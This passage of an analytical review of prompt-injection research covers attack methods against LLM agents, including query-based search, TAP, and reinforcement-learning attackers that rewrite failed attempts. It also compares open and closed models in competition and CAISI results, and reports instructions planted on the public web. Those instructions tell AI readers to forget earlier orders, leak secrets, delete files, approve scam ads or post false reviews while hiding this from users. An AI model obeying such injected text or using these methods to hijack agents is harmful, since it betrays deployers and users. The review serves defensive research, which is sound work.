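RPO and Circuit Breakers guard against jailbreaks, and the others guard mainly against prompt injection. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task. The researchers used different benchmarks for different defences and picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each, so the table can't be used to rank the defences or the attacks.

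The search results come from 80 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email, calendars and a messaging service. They depend heavily on the model being defended. The search's success rates against spotlighting and sandwiching were above 95% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open-weight models, but only 47% and 69% respectively on GPT-5 Mini. With no added defence, the search reached 75% on GPT-5 Mini, although AgentDojo's standard attack text never worked on that model. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also raise the GPT-5 Mini figures.

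When the search succeeded, it usually took few tries. Without an added defence, the median was 13 tries on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and 58 on GPT-5 Mini. The highest median for any combination of model and defence was 110. These medians exclude tasks on which the search failed after 800 tries.

Some of the other attacks used information that a closed service may withhold. The reinforcement learning attack on StruQ scored each attempt by the probability the model gave to the target words, and the attacks on RPO, Circuit Breakers and Data Sentinel used similar scores. The search program used against the classifiers received the classifier's confidence as feedback. An attacker who saw only the model's answers would probably have needed more tries.

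Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable", because a slight change of wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. They recommend attacks that work on the text directly. If they are right, gradients add little to attacks on text. Pandya and colleagues' results support this view, since GCG did about as well with randomly chosen candidates as with candidates chosen using the gradient. But Nasr and colleagues tried gradient attacks on only one of the 12 defences, and there the attacks did almost as well as reinforcement learning. Results were also close on the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, where *Claudini*'s best methods, which used the weights, succeeded every time and the search without the weights succeeded 96% of the time, though on different tasks.

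People did better than the programs. More than 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes, and between them they beat all 40 challenges, though most individual submissions failed. On the 29 challenges that the search program attempted, it succeeded in 69%, while the best contestant who tried all of them succeeded in 75%. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, whereas someone replying to the news bot would see only its posts.

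The search attack was not tested against system-level defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because it would certainly have failed on most of the chosen tasks.

### Google's attacks on its own model

Google has Gemini's weights, so it can test attacks that use the model's gradients, such as GCG. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, May 2025) reports that Google DeepMind stopped testing GCG because, in early trials, a search without gradients was more efficient at producing texts that worked across many prompts.

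In their main scenario, an assistant reads an email or calendar entry that contains hostile text. The attacker wants the assistant to send out private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker does not know the conversation, so the team measured how often a single text worked across 500 conversations that they had not used to develop it. This task is harder and more realistic than the one in *Fun-tuning*.

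Researchers compared three attacks. Beam search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise the probability of the desired tool call. Actor-critic also uses probabilities, but one language model writes the text and another suggests improvements. TAP uses only the target's answers, developing several drafts at once and dropping the weak ones.

With an attack like TAP, it is hard to tell a near miss from a complete failure. Gemini often sent the email with the word "PLACEHOLDER" where the secret should have been, and the team could not tell whether such an attempt was worth pursuing. They settled on counting the edits needed to turn Gemini's answer into the desired tool call.

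The table shows how well the best text worked against the Flash versions of two Gemini generations. The number of queries needed to find that text is in brackets.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% (2,700) | 53.6% (2,160) | 100% (4,320) | 94.6% (2,160) |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% (540) | 40.8% (1,560) | 96.8% (16,740) | 59.6% (12,480) |
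| Beam search | 74.8% (12,519) | 4.2% (12,519) | 98.6% (125,188) | 0% |

TAP used the least information and had the highest success rate in every column. A text that was highly successful against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost the attacker less than $10.

Between the two generations, Google trained Gemini on thousands of successful attacks paired with safe responses. The attacks' success rate fell by 47 percentage points on average, and the team saw no noticeable loss in ordinary performance. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain why TAP still nearly always worked on the calendar. Testing with a fixed set of attacks developed on Gemini 2.0 made the improvement look much larger, with the success rate falling from 92% to 18%. The team warns that better models are not automatically safer, since a model that follows instructions more faithfully can be easier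 to hijack.

OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to attack its own models. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using it to find and fix weaknesses in a browser agent. In July 2026 the company presented GPT-Red, an attacking model that it trains together with defending models. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-Red's help and reported that it failed one-sixth as often on the company's hardest direct injection benchmark as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. That benchmark does not test hostile web pages, and the ratio does not show how often either model failed.

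### Attackers that learn from failure

More recent black-box attacks are designed to use more information from each failed attempt. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) hides the attacker's instruction in one of several disguises, such as an error message or a configuration field. After each attempt, a program records whether the agent obeyed the instruction, partly obeyed it, ignored it or detected the attack. A language model then uses this record and the earlier attempts to rewrite the text.

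The tests covered four models on two benchmarks for agents that use tools. They used 510 cases from AgentDojo, with at most seven rounds per disguise, and 248 from InjecAgent, with at most ten.

| Model | AgentDojo, standard text | AgentDojo, IterInject | InjecAgent, standard text | InjecAgent, IterInject | Average round of first success, InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 17.5% | 0% | 33.1% | 6.2 |
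| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 26.5% | 2.0% | 44.8% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 47.8% | 3.2% | 90.3% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 32.4% | 3.6% | 64.5% | 3.0 |

The AgentDojo results are far below those of Nasr and colleagues, who attacked other models. Effort may account for much of the difference. Chen and colleagues had a model with 8 billion parameters do the rewriting over a few rounds, while Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 800 tries.

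Chen and colleagues also attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and achieved five of nine goals. They ran the software with MiniMax-M2.1 in place of a Claude model and approved all its actions automatically, so the result is weak evidence about Claude models. They used 39 disguises per goal and up to ten rounds for each. The attacks leaked information every time but never fully succeeded in making a lasting change to a file.

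The team found that successive rewrites drew more of Qwen3.5-27B's attention to the hostile text, mainly in layers 31 to 47 of 64. When they blocked attention to that text in those layers, 9 of 28 previously successful attacks failed. Pandya and colleagues had used the weights to directly increase attention to the attacker's instruction. The rewriting model produced a similar effect without access to the weights, just by reading the agent's responses.

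Reinforcement learning goes a step further and trains the attacking model itself. Its main difficulty is that a strong defence gives the attacker almost nothing to learn from. In the usual method, the attacker writes a group of drafts, and each draft *i* gets a reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub> of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Training then makes a draft more or less likely according to its advantage,

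*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *r̄*) / σ

where *r̄* is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. (A small constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) If every draft fails, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. With a 1% chance of success per draft, this happens to 90% of groups of ten.

RL-Hammer, from Wen and colleagues' *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trains an attacker against an undefended model and a defended one together, so that some of its drafts succeed. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that RL-Hammer still performed poorly on hard benchmarks, possibly because what works on the undefended model poorly predicts what works on the defended one. Their method trains the attacker against the defended model alone. While successes are rare, it rewards the attacker for varying its drafts and gives each success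 extra weight, for example up to five times the normal amount.

Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset and tested it on 13 benchmarks, with ten drafts per case. It succeeded more often than the seven other attacks they tried, and it also worked in agent tests against two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano. The ten drafts exclude training queries, which can be numerous. Nasr and colleagues' version required 160 queries per example, in 32 sessions of five tries.

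### The price of being watched

Hidden weights do not prevent any of these attacks, but an attacker who lacks the weights has to send queries to someone. If they practise on the live news bot at one reply a minute, the number of queries matters a great deal:

- 14 tries, about the median for an undefended model in Nasr and colleagues' search, take a quarter of an hour.
- 2,160 tries, which TAP needed against Gemini 2.5, take a day and a half.
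- 125,188 tries, the most that beam search needed, take 87 days.

A moderator could easily miss fourteen strange replies. However, the search program had access to the agent's full output, and nobody knows how many tries it would need with only the published summaries.

If the model is closed, the attacker can practise through the developer's own interface, and the prices in the Gemini studies would deter almost nobody. The developer's records and limits may also stop few attackers. Labunets and colleagues observed that their training jobs looked like ordinary ones to Google. The researchers never reached a limit on the number of jobs, and they could have spread the work over several accounts. Shi and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker who faced no rate limits or monitoring. None of these studies measured how often a provider would notice and stop such an attack, so the strongest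 practical argument for keeping weights hidden remains untested.

An attacker who downloads the model can run the same methods in private and train an attacking model for as long as their hardware allows. This privacy is probably a bigger advantage than access to gradients when the attack is hostile text. Gradients may matter more for images meant to make a model obey an instruction, because those images seldom transfer from one model to another.

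## How open and closed models compare under the same attacks

The experiments described so far can't show whether open-weight models are easier to hijack than closed ones, because each team chose its own models, tasks and attacks. A fair comparison needs the same attackers and tasks for both kinds. The largest such test is the competition that CAISI helped to analyse. The AI security company Gray Swan hosted it and published the results in March 2026.

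### Thirteen models and 464 attackers

Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports on a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to compromise AI agents. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen.

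One scenario resembles the news bot's situation. A user asks a shopping agent to post a five-star review, and the agent first reads the existing reviews, one of which the participant has written. The participant tries to make the agent post a one-star review and tell the user it posted the five-star one. As in every scenario, an attempt counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user.

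Attack success rates per attempt in the competition ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. The open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking had a rate of 4.8%, and the other two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for about a fifth of all successful attacks.

Four of the 13 models were open-weight. One, SecAlign 70B, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Meta trained further to resist injection. After the competition, the organisers removed near-duplicate attacks and kept up to nine successful ones per model in each scenario. The number they kept roughly measures how many different ways people found to break each model.

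| Model | Weights | Successful attacks kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 344 |
| Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 315 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 276 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Closed | 272 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 253 |
| SecAlign 70B | Open | 217 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 211 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 182 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 150 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 143 |
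| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 109 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 44 |

DeepSeek V3.1, SecAlign 70B and Kimi K2 Thinking don't accept images, so they weren't tested in the eight computer-use scenarios, which probably lowered their counts. GPT-5.1's count is also lower because it was added late. Even so, all four open models rank below the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and near Amazon's two Nova models. Participants broke DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario each was tested in, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

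General ability explains little of the difference in attack success rates between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Across all the models, the correlation between GPQA Diamond scores and attack success rates was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance.

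The published rates understate one part of the news bot's risk because they count only attempts in which the model both took the harmful action and hid it. No user reads the news bot's output before it goes out, so an attacker has nobody to hide from, and the rates for the action alone are more relevant. Gemini took the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in only about half of those. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the action in 1% to 3% of attempts. However, participants could see the agent's whole conversation, an advantage that someone who writes a hostile web page doesn't have.

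Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its models had the best results. But Gray Swan ran the competition, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. The models with more breaks also did not have more participants attacking them.

### Attacks that work on one model and are tried on another

The organisers then ran each of the 2,679 attacks they had kept once against each of the 13 models and two others. Models without image support skipped the attacks that needed it. The results form a matrix, with a row for each model that an attack originally succeeded against and a column for each model it was tried on. Four sets of attacks show the pattern.

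| Model the attacks originally beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% on a second run | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Above 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Above 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

The figures in the first row are rough because they come from only 44 attacks, each tried once. The zero in the last row is more reliable, because if none of 276 attacks worked, the true rate is unlikely to be much above 1%.

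The organisers think that attacks on the strongest models exploit weaknesses in the way all language models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models use simpler tricks. A more ordinary explanation fits the matrix about as well. If models differ mainly in how persuasive a text must be to get past them, any text that works on the most resistant model will usually work on the rest. However, a single template worked on nine models in 21 scenarios with small changes of wording, which favours the idea of a shared weakness. The template presented everything the agent was doing as a simulation and the attacker's text as the simulation's control panel.

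Attacks written by people transferred between unrelated models much more reliably than the machine-optimised strings and images in earlier experiments. This weakens both the argument that hidden weights protect a bot and the argument that an attacker needs a private copy of the model. Someone who wants to hijack the news bot could practise on Opus 4.5 through Anthropic's interface. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, finding a text that works would take 200 tries on average. That text would then have roughly an even chance or better of working on whatever model the bot runs, so the attacker would not have to identify it. Practising on a copy of the model the attacker thinks the bot runs takes fewer tries, but the resulting text may fail if the guess is wrong and the real model is stronger.

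The average success rate across all the attacks was highest on Qwen3 VL, at 53%, followed by Nova 1 Premier at 51% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 45%. It was 2.5% on Opus 4.5. These averages give more weight to attacks from the weaker models, which supplied most of the collection.

Gray Swan published 95 of the attacks, all of which had beaten Qwen3 VL and failed on every closed model. Dziemian calls them "safe to publish without compromising proprietary systems". They are less safe for anyone who runs Qwen3 VL, since an attacker can now download 95 texts that have already worked on it. The closed models' developers received the attacks on their own models and on the open-weight ones to use in training. Publishing the 95 attacks is defensible because researchers need public examples and deployers can use them for testing, but it puts the risk on deployers who had no part in the decision.

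The 95 attacks are limited evidence about open weights. They confirm that Qwen3 VL was vulnerable to attacks that several closed models resisted. They do not show that publishing the weights caused this, since the attackers used the same interface as everyone else. Each attack was also tried only once on each closed model, and successful attacks in this collection often failed when rerun on the same model. A few of the 95 might therefore work on a closed model at a second attempt.

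### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM

In September 2025, CAISI also ran its own comparison, testing three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four US models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

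The 12-fold figure can't serve as an estimate of how much less secure open-weight models are. It doesn't give the underlying rates, which could be 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%, and a deployer would react differently to each. The evaluation also compares models by country, and one of its four US models, gpt-oss, is itself open-weight. The announcement has a political purpose too, and quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". None of this makes the measurement wrong, and DeepSeek V3.1's poor showing in the competition is consistent with it.

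Ten months later, an open-weight model did much better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff ran agents in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid attacks in them. They used two methods:

- They took 31 attack texts from public sources. For each model, malicious task and hiding place, they picked the text that did best on a set of practice scenarios and measured its success on different ones. None of the attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2.
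- They let an automated system search for attacks tailored to each model, and recorded the best success rate it had reached after each candidate. GLM-5.2 withstood more candidates than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the closed US ones.

CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. The caution is appropriate because the automated test used only one malicious task, hidden in one place, with five runs per model.

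The perfect result on public attacks deserves even more caution because attacks written for a particular model can succeed far more often. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack hijacked it in 11% of scenarios. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the user tasks in a simulated office, and tried them on the remaining tasks. The success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked, without being adapted, in simulated banking, travel and messaging settings.

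In the IterInject experiments, the standard injection never worked on GLM-5.1, a model from the same family as GLM-5.2, in one of the two benchmarks, but a program that rewrote failed attempts succeeded in a third of cases. Developers can train a model on public attacks, either deliberately or because the attacks appear in web text, so a zero success rate for those attacks is weak evidence that the model will resist attackers who adapt.

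CAISI's January 2025 work also measured how repeating an attack affects its success rate. Across five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the average success rate rose from 57% with one try per attack to 80% after 25 tries.

The average implies that all 25 tries failed in about a fifth of the cases. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, so in those cases the attack was failing for some lasting reason and not through bad luck in the sampling. The same dependence between tries makes twenty identical bots fail together. In the Gray Swan competition, by contrast, people kept changing their texts, and Dziemian found that successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate, with no sign of levelling off.

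In July 2026, the government report *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* examined how well a newer Chinese open model can attack computer systems. It did not test how easily someone else could take control of the model through text it reads, which a third-party deployer would need to know.

### What else differs between the models

In most comparisons, the open and closed models differ in several ways at once. Training is probably the most important difference, and *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) isolates it fairly well. It ran the same injections on Llama 3.3 70B, with and without SecAlign's extra training, and on several closed models. It recorded how often each model obeyed the injected text, and how often it left that text out of its task when it should have treated it as ordinary material.

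| Model | Weights | Obeyed the injection | Dropped the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 52.2% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 30.7% | 22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 18.2% | 31.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 14.8% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | Open | 0.7% | 29.0% |

One open-weight model has both the worst score in this table, before further training, and the best, after it. So public weights do not by themselves make a model obey injections. However, the trained model also dropped text about eight times as often as the original. If the news bot did that, its summaries might omit a genuine passage that looked suspicious. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the project's website, *SecFid*, reports on 574 injections that had hijacked the untrained model. With SecAlign, the model properly treated 54% of them as data and dropped another 37%.

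The table also shows how misleading a fixed test can be. SecAlign looks about twenty times as safe as Opus 4.6 here, but in the competition, where people adapted their attacks, the organisers collected 217 successful attacks on SecAlign 70B and only 44 on the slightly older Opus 4.5, which also faced more scenarios. *Meta SecAlign* (2025) also reports better security on fixed benchmarks than several closed models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with comparable performance. SecAlign's licence allows only non-commercial research, so an ordinary news company could not use the model.

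Outside groups can still train other models to resist attacks, but only if they can download the weights. *SecPO* (2026) trained the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B on attacks generated in advance and reports that the model resisted attacks better than with SecAlign's method, while its average score on six general benchmarks stayed at about 89%.

A model's developer predicts its resistance to attack better than its openness does. Claude models had the lowest attack success rates in the 2026 competition, and Gray Swan reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the most robust model in an earlier one, with a rate of 1.47%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also closed, had the highest rate in the 2026 competition. But developer and openness largely go together. Anthropic releases no open-weight models, and DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main ones, so comparing the two companies can't separate the effects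 of their training methods from those of their release policies. A cleaner test would compare an open model with a closed one of similar age and size from the same company, such as OpenAI, which makes both.

Age and size account for some of the largest gaps. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted injections in synthetic documents for models that write compliance paperwork. Three small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters and up to three years old, followed the injected instructions 84 to 90% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 5, a recent commercial model, did so 10.7% of the time, and GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024, did so 55.8% of the time. The gap between the two closed models was 45 percentage points, larger than the 28 points between GPT-4o and the most resistant open model.

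When open and closed models are closer in age, their attack success rates overlap. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a table on a site that collects benchmark results, lists five models from May 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.7%, followed by the open-weight Kimi K2.5 at 16.6%, GPT-5.3-Codex at 27.2%, the open-weight GLM-5 at 27.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 29.6%. Five models are too few to generalize from, but on this benchmark, a deployer who chose Gemini 3.1 Pro over Kimi K2.5 because it was closed would have picked the more vulnerable model.

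Another difference is whether the model reasons before it answers. Gray Swan switched reasoning off by default, which may have put models that rely on it at a disadvantage. The few available measurements suggest that the effect is modest. In the transfer tests, 30% of attacks worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* found that reasoning lowered the attack success rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 30.7% to 27.7%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, different amounts of reasoning moved the rate slightly up or down. Differences of this size are too small to explain the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5, though they might change the order of models with similar rates.

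Developers of closed models often run classifiers around the model that customers never see. Gray Swan asked providers to switch these off, so its comparison covered the models alone. In its GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI tested the closed models as the public gets them, with their hosted safeguards on, and ran the open ones on its own servers without added safeguards. Some of the closed models' longer resistance may therefore come from the filters. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI had also tested DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights and not through the company's own service.

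Gray Swan's comparison is better suited to a researcher who wants to know whether open models are inherently weaker. CAISI's is more useful to the news group, which is choosing between a rented model and a downloaded one, because a downloaded model comes without filters and the group would have to add its own.

### What the comparisons leave out

None of these tests measured attacks that exploit access to the weights. The competition hid the models' names, so participants could not have known which one to download and practise on. CAISI used the same automated search on closed and open models, so the search can't have depended on access to weights.

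This omission affects how a deployer should interpret a success rate per attempt. If the attacker rehearses on a private copy, most of the failures happen there, and the risk to the deployed bot depends on how often an attack that has worked once will work again. In the organisers' second run, attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL succeeded again about half the time or more. The attacker's first public attempt might therefore have roughly even odds of success, even if only a few per cent of the private attempts worked. The odds would be lower to the extent that the bot's system prompt and surrounding text differ from the attacker's reconstruction.

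Gradients could improve the attacker's chances, but perhaps only slightly, since a search without the weights already broke Meta-SecAlign almost every time. Researchers could directly measure how much the weights help by giving two groups of attackers the same bot and the same amount of time, and letting only one group download the bot's model.

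## What has been found planted on the public web

Several groups have searched the public web for instructions addressed to language models and found thousands. Most are jokes, advertising or protests against scraping (the automated copying of web pages), but a few are attempts at fraud, theft or sabotage.

### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues made the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to forget earlier instructions. The sample contained 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They gathered phrases from published work and created more by swapping in synonyms.

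A matching phrase is weak evidence of a planted instruction, because tutorials and news articles quote the same words. Two reviewers sorted the 27,860 matches, handling near-identical ones as a group, and kept those that function as instructions to a model. That left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million. The team found another 3,312, for a total of 15,387, through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet addresses and so reach servers that no web page links to.

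At that rate, a news bot that opened 200 random pages a day would encounter a planted instruction about once every 20 months. But readers choose the pages the bot opens, and a reader who wants to hijack it will link to a page with an instruction on it, so the average for the whole web is a poor guide to the risk from a deliberate attack.

The total also depends heavily on a few sources, since 54 wordings account for 95% of the instructions. A request for a story about some subject appears on 1,463 pages, all on two hosts. An order to return a fixed string indefinitely appears on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the collection. Almost the same number (1,017) send a technical field named X-LLM, so a single administrator or piece of software probably added the order to a thousand servers.

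Many of the instructions are old. When the team looked up the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, 66% of the copies from a year before already contained an instruction. Instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000 and a million.

### What the companies searched

Google published a scan of the same archive in April 2026. Three security companies have also reported on planted instructions: Palo Alto Networks in *Fooling AI Agents*, by its research group Unit 42; Forcepoint in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*; and Zscaler in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

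| Report | What it searched | How it found instructions | What it published | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Several Common Crawl editions of 2 to 3 billion pages each | Known phrases, then classification by Gemini, then human review | Examples and a trend, no total | Sells AI products and describes their defences |
| Unit 42 | The company's own monitoring data | Method not described in detail | 12 cases and percentages, no total | Sells web filtering and AI security |
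| Sewani | Live sites that Forcepoint's monitoring flagged | Four phrases, then analysis by hand | Ten pages | Sells a service that blocks such pages |
| Zscaler | Not a scan | Investigation of suspicious sites | Two campaigns with 11 web addresses | Sells a service that detects such pages |

None of these reports gives a usable estimate of how common the instructions are. Google found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025 but gave no starting figure, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. A single large site could account for the increase. The counts also overlap, since Unit 42's list includes one of the ten pages in Sewani's list and one of Zscaler's 11 addresses.

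### Hidden from people, and often from the bot as well

About half of the 15,387 instructions in the academic study are in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page. The reviewers accepted every match in a header as genuine, reasoning that normal headers don't contain such phrases. Other instructions are in comments in the page's code or in data meant for search engines. Together, these places hold 70% of the instructions, and browsers don't display them. The news bot wouldn't read them either, because its program keeps only the text of the page.

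That leaves 4,608 instructions in ordinary page elements. When Khodayari and colleagues loaded those pages in January 2026, 2,703 of the instructions were invisible, 236 were visible and most of the rest were gone. The usual tricks, which hide text from people but not from the news bot, were to match the text to the background colour, shrink it, cover it or place it outside the visible area. The study counts text as invisible if its contrast is below the level that accessibility guidelines recommend, so some of it may only be hard to read.

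Unit 42 found a much larger share in visible text, which was the most common delivery method in its data, at 37.8%. The two figures come from different collections, and neither is a random sample of attacks.

### Jokes, protests and advertising

Site operators had placed 81% of the instructions found in Common Crawl. Another 18% came from people who publish on someone else's platform, for example in job advertisements, and 2% came from users in comments and forum posts. Khodayari and colleagues inferred the aims of the instructions from their wording. The table shows the main groups in the whole collection, and an instruction can count towards more than one.

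| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the output useless, for example by filling it with random numbers | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Stop the reuse of personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Run a harmful command | 157 | 24 |
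| Leak a system prompt or other secrets | 13 | 10 |

The team classes the first group as offensive, but many of the people behind it probably see themselves as defending their work. One example in the group is an order to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 found the same order on Eric Bailey's blog and lists the page among its indicators of compromise, a term security companies normally use for signs of a break-in. In *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, Bailey describes feeling numb on learning that OpenAI had taken the blog's text without permission. Bailey doubts the usefulness of robots.txt, the file in which site owners ask crawlers to stay away, because it is only a social contract.

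The idea spread among friends. Go Make Things' *Poisoning the AI well* describes how another blogger adopted it but asked for a sea shanty instead of cabbages. The post compares the effect to "throwing paint on a fur coat".

Some job advertisements tell AI systems to begin the application with a particular phrase, so that the employer can spot automated applicants. Google also found pranks that change an assistant's tone, and site owners who ask for extra context in summaries of their pages. One site tries to lure AI readers to a page that never stops sending text. The owner may only want to stop scrapers, but a news bot with no time limit on downloads would get stuck there too.

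Promotional instructions are closer to what someone attacking the news bot would want. The 1,521 found include 542 to cite a page, 502 to give positive reviews, and 48 to recommend a job candidate.

Microsoft (2026) reviewed 60 days of email traffic and found 50 promotional prompts from 31 real companies, including one that sells security products. The prompts were hidden in links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opens the reader's own assistant with the prompt already filled in. The prompt requests a summary and includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Anyone can make such buttons with a free software package, which is marketed as a way to get cited in AI answers.

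These prompts arrive as the user's own message, so they are not strictly indirect injections. Microsoft gives no success rates for them. The news bot doesn't click buttons, but if it had a memory, a similar request in the text of a page could bias its summaries for weeks.

### Fraud, theft and sabotage

Unit 42 describes the most elaborate fraud, a scam advertisement for "military glasses". The scammers hid an instruction on the page for any AI system that reviews advertisements to approve the ad. They planted it 24 times, disguised in different ways with invisible characters, several languages, and code that assembles the text only after the page has loaded. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this fooled a working ad checker. Other web pages in its report contain instructions to make a donation, buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal.

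Zscaler traced a group of fake sites to ten code repositories on GitHub. One site poses as the documentation for a Python library and claims that developers need a $3 licence key. It repeats the claim in hidden text and in data meant for search engines, where an AI agent may find it. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet has received payments, but they were larger than $3, so there is no sign that an agent sent them. A second campaign imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and uses hidden text to tell models to rank the fake site as the official one. This second kind is the greater danger for the news bot, which cannot pay anyone but can publish a false claim and a link.

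Attempts at data theft are rare. Google found only a few, and the example it published is a site owner's experiment. Sewani shows a page containing a request for a secret API key, a password that one program uses to access another. The same text includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the hacking-contest term for a puzzle's answer, so the page may be part of a contest.

Sabotage mostly consists of one-line instructions to delete files or databases. Data destruction made up 14.2% of the aims Unit 42 saw. Unit 42 rates it as critical, but it grades severity by the harm an instruction would do if a model obeyed it, so a prank that no agent could carry out still counts as critical. Google considers the deletion commands it found unlikely to succeed, and the news bot has no tool that could run them.

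The same wording turns up on several sites, which Sewani suggests is because attackers share organised tools. Bloggers copying one another would explain this just as well, and Khodayari and colleagues saw no evidence of coordination in a much larger collection. Sewani also interprets a code comment labelled "AI funnies" as cover for an attack, but it seems more likely that the label is accurate.

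### Whether the planted instructions work

Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different instructions at random and had 13 models, 11 of them open-weight, summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, making 5,200 runs, and the researchers checked every answer by hand. The models followed the instructions in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

| Form of the page | Obeyed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer |
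|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

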